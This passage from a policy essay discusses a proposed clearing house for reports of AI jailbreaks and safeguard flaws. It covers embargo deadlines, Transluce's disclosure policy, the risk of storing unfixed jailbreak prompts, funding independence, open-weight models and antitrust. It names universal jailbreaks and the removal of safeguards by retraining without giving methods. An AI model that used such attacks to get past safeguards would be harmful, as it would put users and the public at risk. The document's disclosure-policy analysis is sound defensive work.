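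Rowan is more difficult. Its staff may have ignored the warning, or the messages may have gone to an abandoned inbox. If the embargo lasted until every company had a fix, Rowan could keep the jailbreak secret indefinitely by doing nothing. If it ended with the first fix, Cedar's quick work would make the jailbreak public while the other three were still vulnerable. Setting one end date for all four companies avoids both problems, though the shared body's staff can extend it for a company that is making real progress.

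On day 65 the clearing house reports that a universal jailbreak affected four companies, that three have fixed it, and that Rowan's model was still vulnerable the day before. It withholds the prompts and the harmful answers. Attackers learn from the report that Rowan is a promising target, which is a real drawback. But the report lets Rowan's customers switch or add their own safeguards, and it gives regulators a reason to call the company. If other businesses host Rowan's model, the clearing house can warn them privately before day 65 so they have time to install a filter.

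The clearing house cannot force Rowan to do anything. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that the clearing house's records could give regulators a basis for mandatory repair deadlines, but a government would still have to pass and enforce such a rule.

### How evaluators set embargoes

Some evaluators already have written rules for these decisions. The AI Evaluator Forum's AEF-1 standard sets minimum conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce, a non-profit that tests AI models, wrote its August 2026 *Responsible Disclosure Policy* to meet requirement 5.4 of that standard. According to the policy, evaluators must under this requirement publish and follow a disclosure policy for the vulnerabilities they find.

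The policy treats security vulnerabilities differently from behavioural flaws. To count as a security vulnerability, a problem must be reproducible, clearly defined and widely considered undesirable. It must also offer attackers meaningful help in causing harm soon, and have a specific fix that the developer could feasibly make. This definition is broader than the CVE Program's because it includes universal jailbreaks and the most severe failures of safeguards against biological or cyber misuse.

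Transluce generally tells the developer about a security vulnerability first and publishes within 60 days if the system is publicly available. The two sides can agree to a longer embargo if the developer is making a good-faith effort to fix the problem. Transluce may also warn other companies whose models may be affected.

Behavioural flaws include flattery, manipulation, hate speech and harmful responses to people in a mental health crisis. Transluce has no standard embargo for these. It considers whether a specific fix exists, whether the developer is likely to make it in time, and whether secrecy would help or hurt the public. If a chatbot encourages people to harm themselves, a 60-day embargo would mainly protect the company, while publicity can help families choose a safer product and is of little use to attackers.

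The distinction is useful, but its test for a security vulnerability oddly excludes a dangerous universal jailbreak that nobody knows how to fix, so the usual rules on advance notice would not apply to it. Transluce can still keep the details secret under an exception for information that would do more harm than good. It would be simpler to base secrecy on the danger of the details and use the prospects for a fix only to set how long the embargo lasts.

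Another exception lets Transluce withhold some of its attack prompts from the developer, so it can later check whether a fix works on examples the developer hasn't seen. Transluce may also give no advance notice to a company that lacks a reasonable disclosure policy with safe harbour or has a record of retaliating against researchers. This gives companies a reason to protect researchers, but their users could be harmed if Transluce published details that attackers could use. Confidentiality agreements can override the whole policy when a developer has given Transluce special access.

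Sixty days is shorter than the 90-day embargo common for software. From January 2027, Anthropic will generally shorten its embargo from 90 days to 30 for high-severity software flaws that its Claude models find, according to the Bureau of AI's *Anthropic's 30-Day AI Vulnerability Disclosure Guide*. The change does not apply to flaws that outsiders report to Anthropic.

The argument for shorter embargoes is that other people may find the same flaw. If the chance of this were 1 per cent a day, the cumulative chance would be 26 per cent after 30 days, 45 per cent after 60 and 60 per cent after 90. The 1 per cent is invented, as nobody has published a reliable rate for jailbreaks. Filters are quicker to update than models, so a clearing house could set an early deadline for a temporary filter and a later one for fixing the model itself.

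### A store of unfixed flaws

A clearing house would hold working attacks on several companies' models, which is a risk. FLARE-AI avoids this risk by storing no reports by default, but a clearing house needs some records to recognise duplicates and check whether old jailbreaks work again.

The risk from theft depends on how much the clearing house keeps. If it receives ten valid jailbreaks a month and each stays open for two months, it will have about 20 unfixed flaws on file at any time. If it keeps every working prompt for a year, it will hold about 120 prompts. Fixed jailbreaks are less useful to a thief, although some may still work on models nobody tested. The shared training dataset in Barton-Cooper and Gleave's proposal would make the store larger and give more people access to it.

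The clearing house could keep a central index of affected models, dates and severity, and store the prompts separately under stricter controls. After a fix, it could delete most of the prompts and keep a few for re-testing. Companies and bounty platforms already risk leaking their records of unfixed flaws, but a single break-in at the clearing house could expose flaws from several companies at once.

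### Funders and independence

If AI companies pay for the clearing house, they may influence its decisions without mentioning a particular case, because staff who depend on a renewed grant will know which rulings could upset the companies.

Proposals for funding independent AI evaluations face the same problem. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* suggests that leading companies pay into a common fund, with the first money coming from the Frontier Model Forum's founding members. It describes philanthropy as too unpredictable and small to support the work alone. *Toward a Better Evaluations Ecosystem* adds that evaluators should not depend on any single funder or give companies seats on their boards.

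These rules help, but would not be enough if the companies could all withdraw together. Five companies that each pay a fifth of the budget have a great deal of power if they act as a group, even though each has little alone. Payments fixed several years in advance would be safer, especially if some of the money came from governments or charities. The people who grade reports should also have no part in raising funds.

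Some companies would benefit without paying. In the invented case, Rowan gets a free warning about a jailbreak while Cedar helps to fund the bounty. The clearing house can't sensibly withhold the warning, because Rowan's users and anyone they might attack would bear the consequences. This is an argument for public funding or a compulsory fee. A voluntary scheme would probably rely on a few large companies, which would make their influence harder to limit.

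### Small developers and open-weight models

Longpre and colleagues expect large companies to connect their software to a shared reporting system more easily than small ones. A start-up may have no security team to answer a report, let alone engineers to process reports automatically. The clearing house could also deliver reports by email and base its fees on each company's revenue.

Small developers might also gain the most from shared defences. FAR.AI launched its leaderboard with a proposed minimum standard for safeguards, made up entirely of defences other developers already use. A start-up could adopt these instead of inventing its own, though it would still need money and staff to run them. Embargo extensions for companies making an honest effort would also help, but they shouldn't excuse a small company from warning its users about a serious danger.

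Embargoes make less sense for open-weight models, which people can download and run themselves. The developer can release a safer version but can't repair or recall the copies already on other people's computers. Publishing a working jailbreak may therefore be dangerous however long the clearing house waits. Transluce's policy allows it to withhold dangerous details, especially when nobody can feasibly patch the model.

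Reporting can still reduce the harm. Many people use open-weight models through hosting companies, which can add filters. Businesses that have built products on the model can also add filters or switch to another model. The developer can use the report when it trains the next version. None of this will stop a skilled attacker with a private copy, but such a person can often remove the model's safeguards by retraining it and may not need a jailbreak.

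### Antitrust law

Antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors that reduce competition, so companies' lawyers may be nervous about any regular exchange among rivals. The Frontier Model Forum says it designed its exchange to comply with antitrust law and protect members' intellectual property, and its members have used the exchange. This is good evidence that a narrow exchange of technical information is workable, but weaker evidence that a clearing house could also set deadlines, grade products and pay bounties.

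The bounties may need the most care. If the developers that fund them also agree on the amounts, they could be jointly holding down researchers' pay. An independent board could set the amounts instead, and each company should remain free to offer more. The clearing house should also keep product plans, prices and release dates out of its discussions, and let each company decide for itself how to fix a flaw.

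A neutral intermediary reduces the need for competitors to talk to each other, but it doesn't remove the legal risk, since companies can also coordinate through a third party. The Forum wants clearer legal protection for responsible sharing. A government could protect the exchange of flaw reports and defences without exempting agreements about wages, prices or products.
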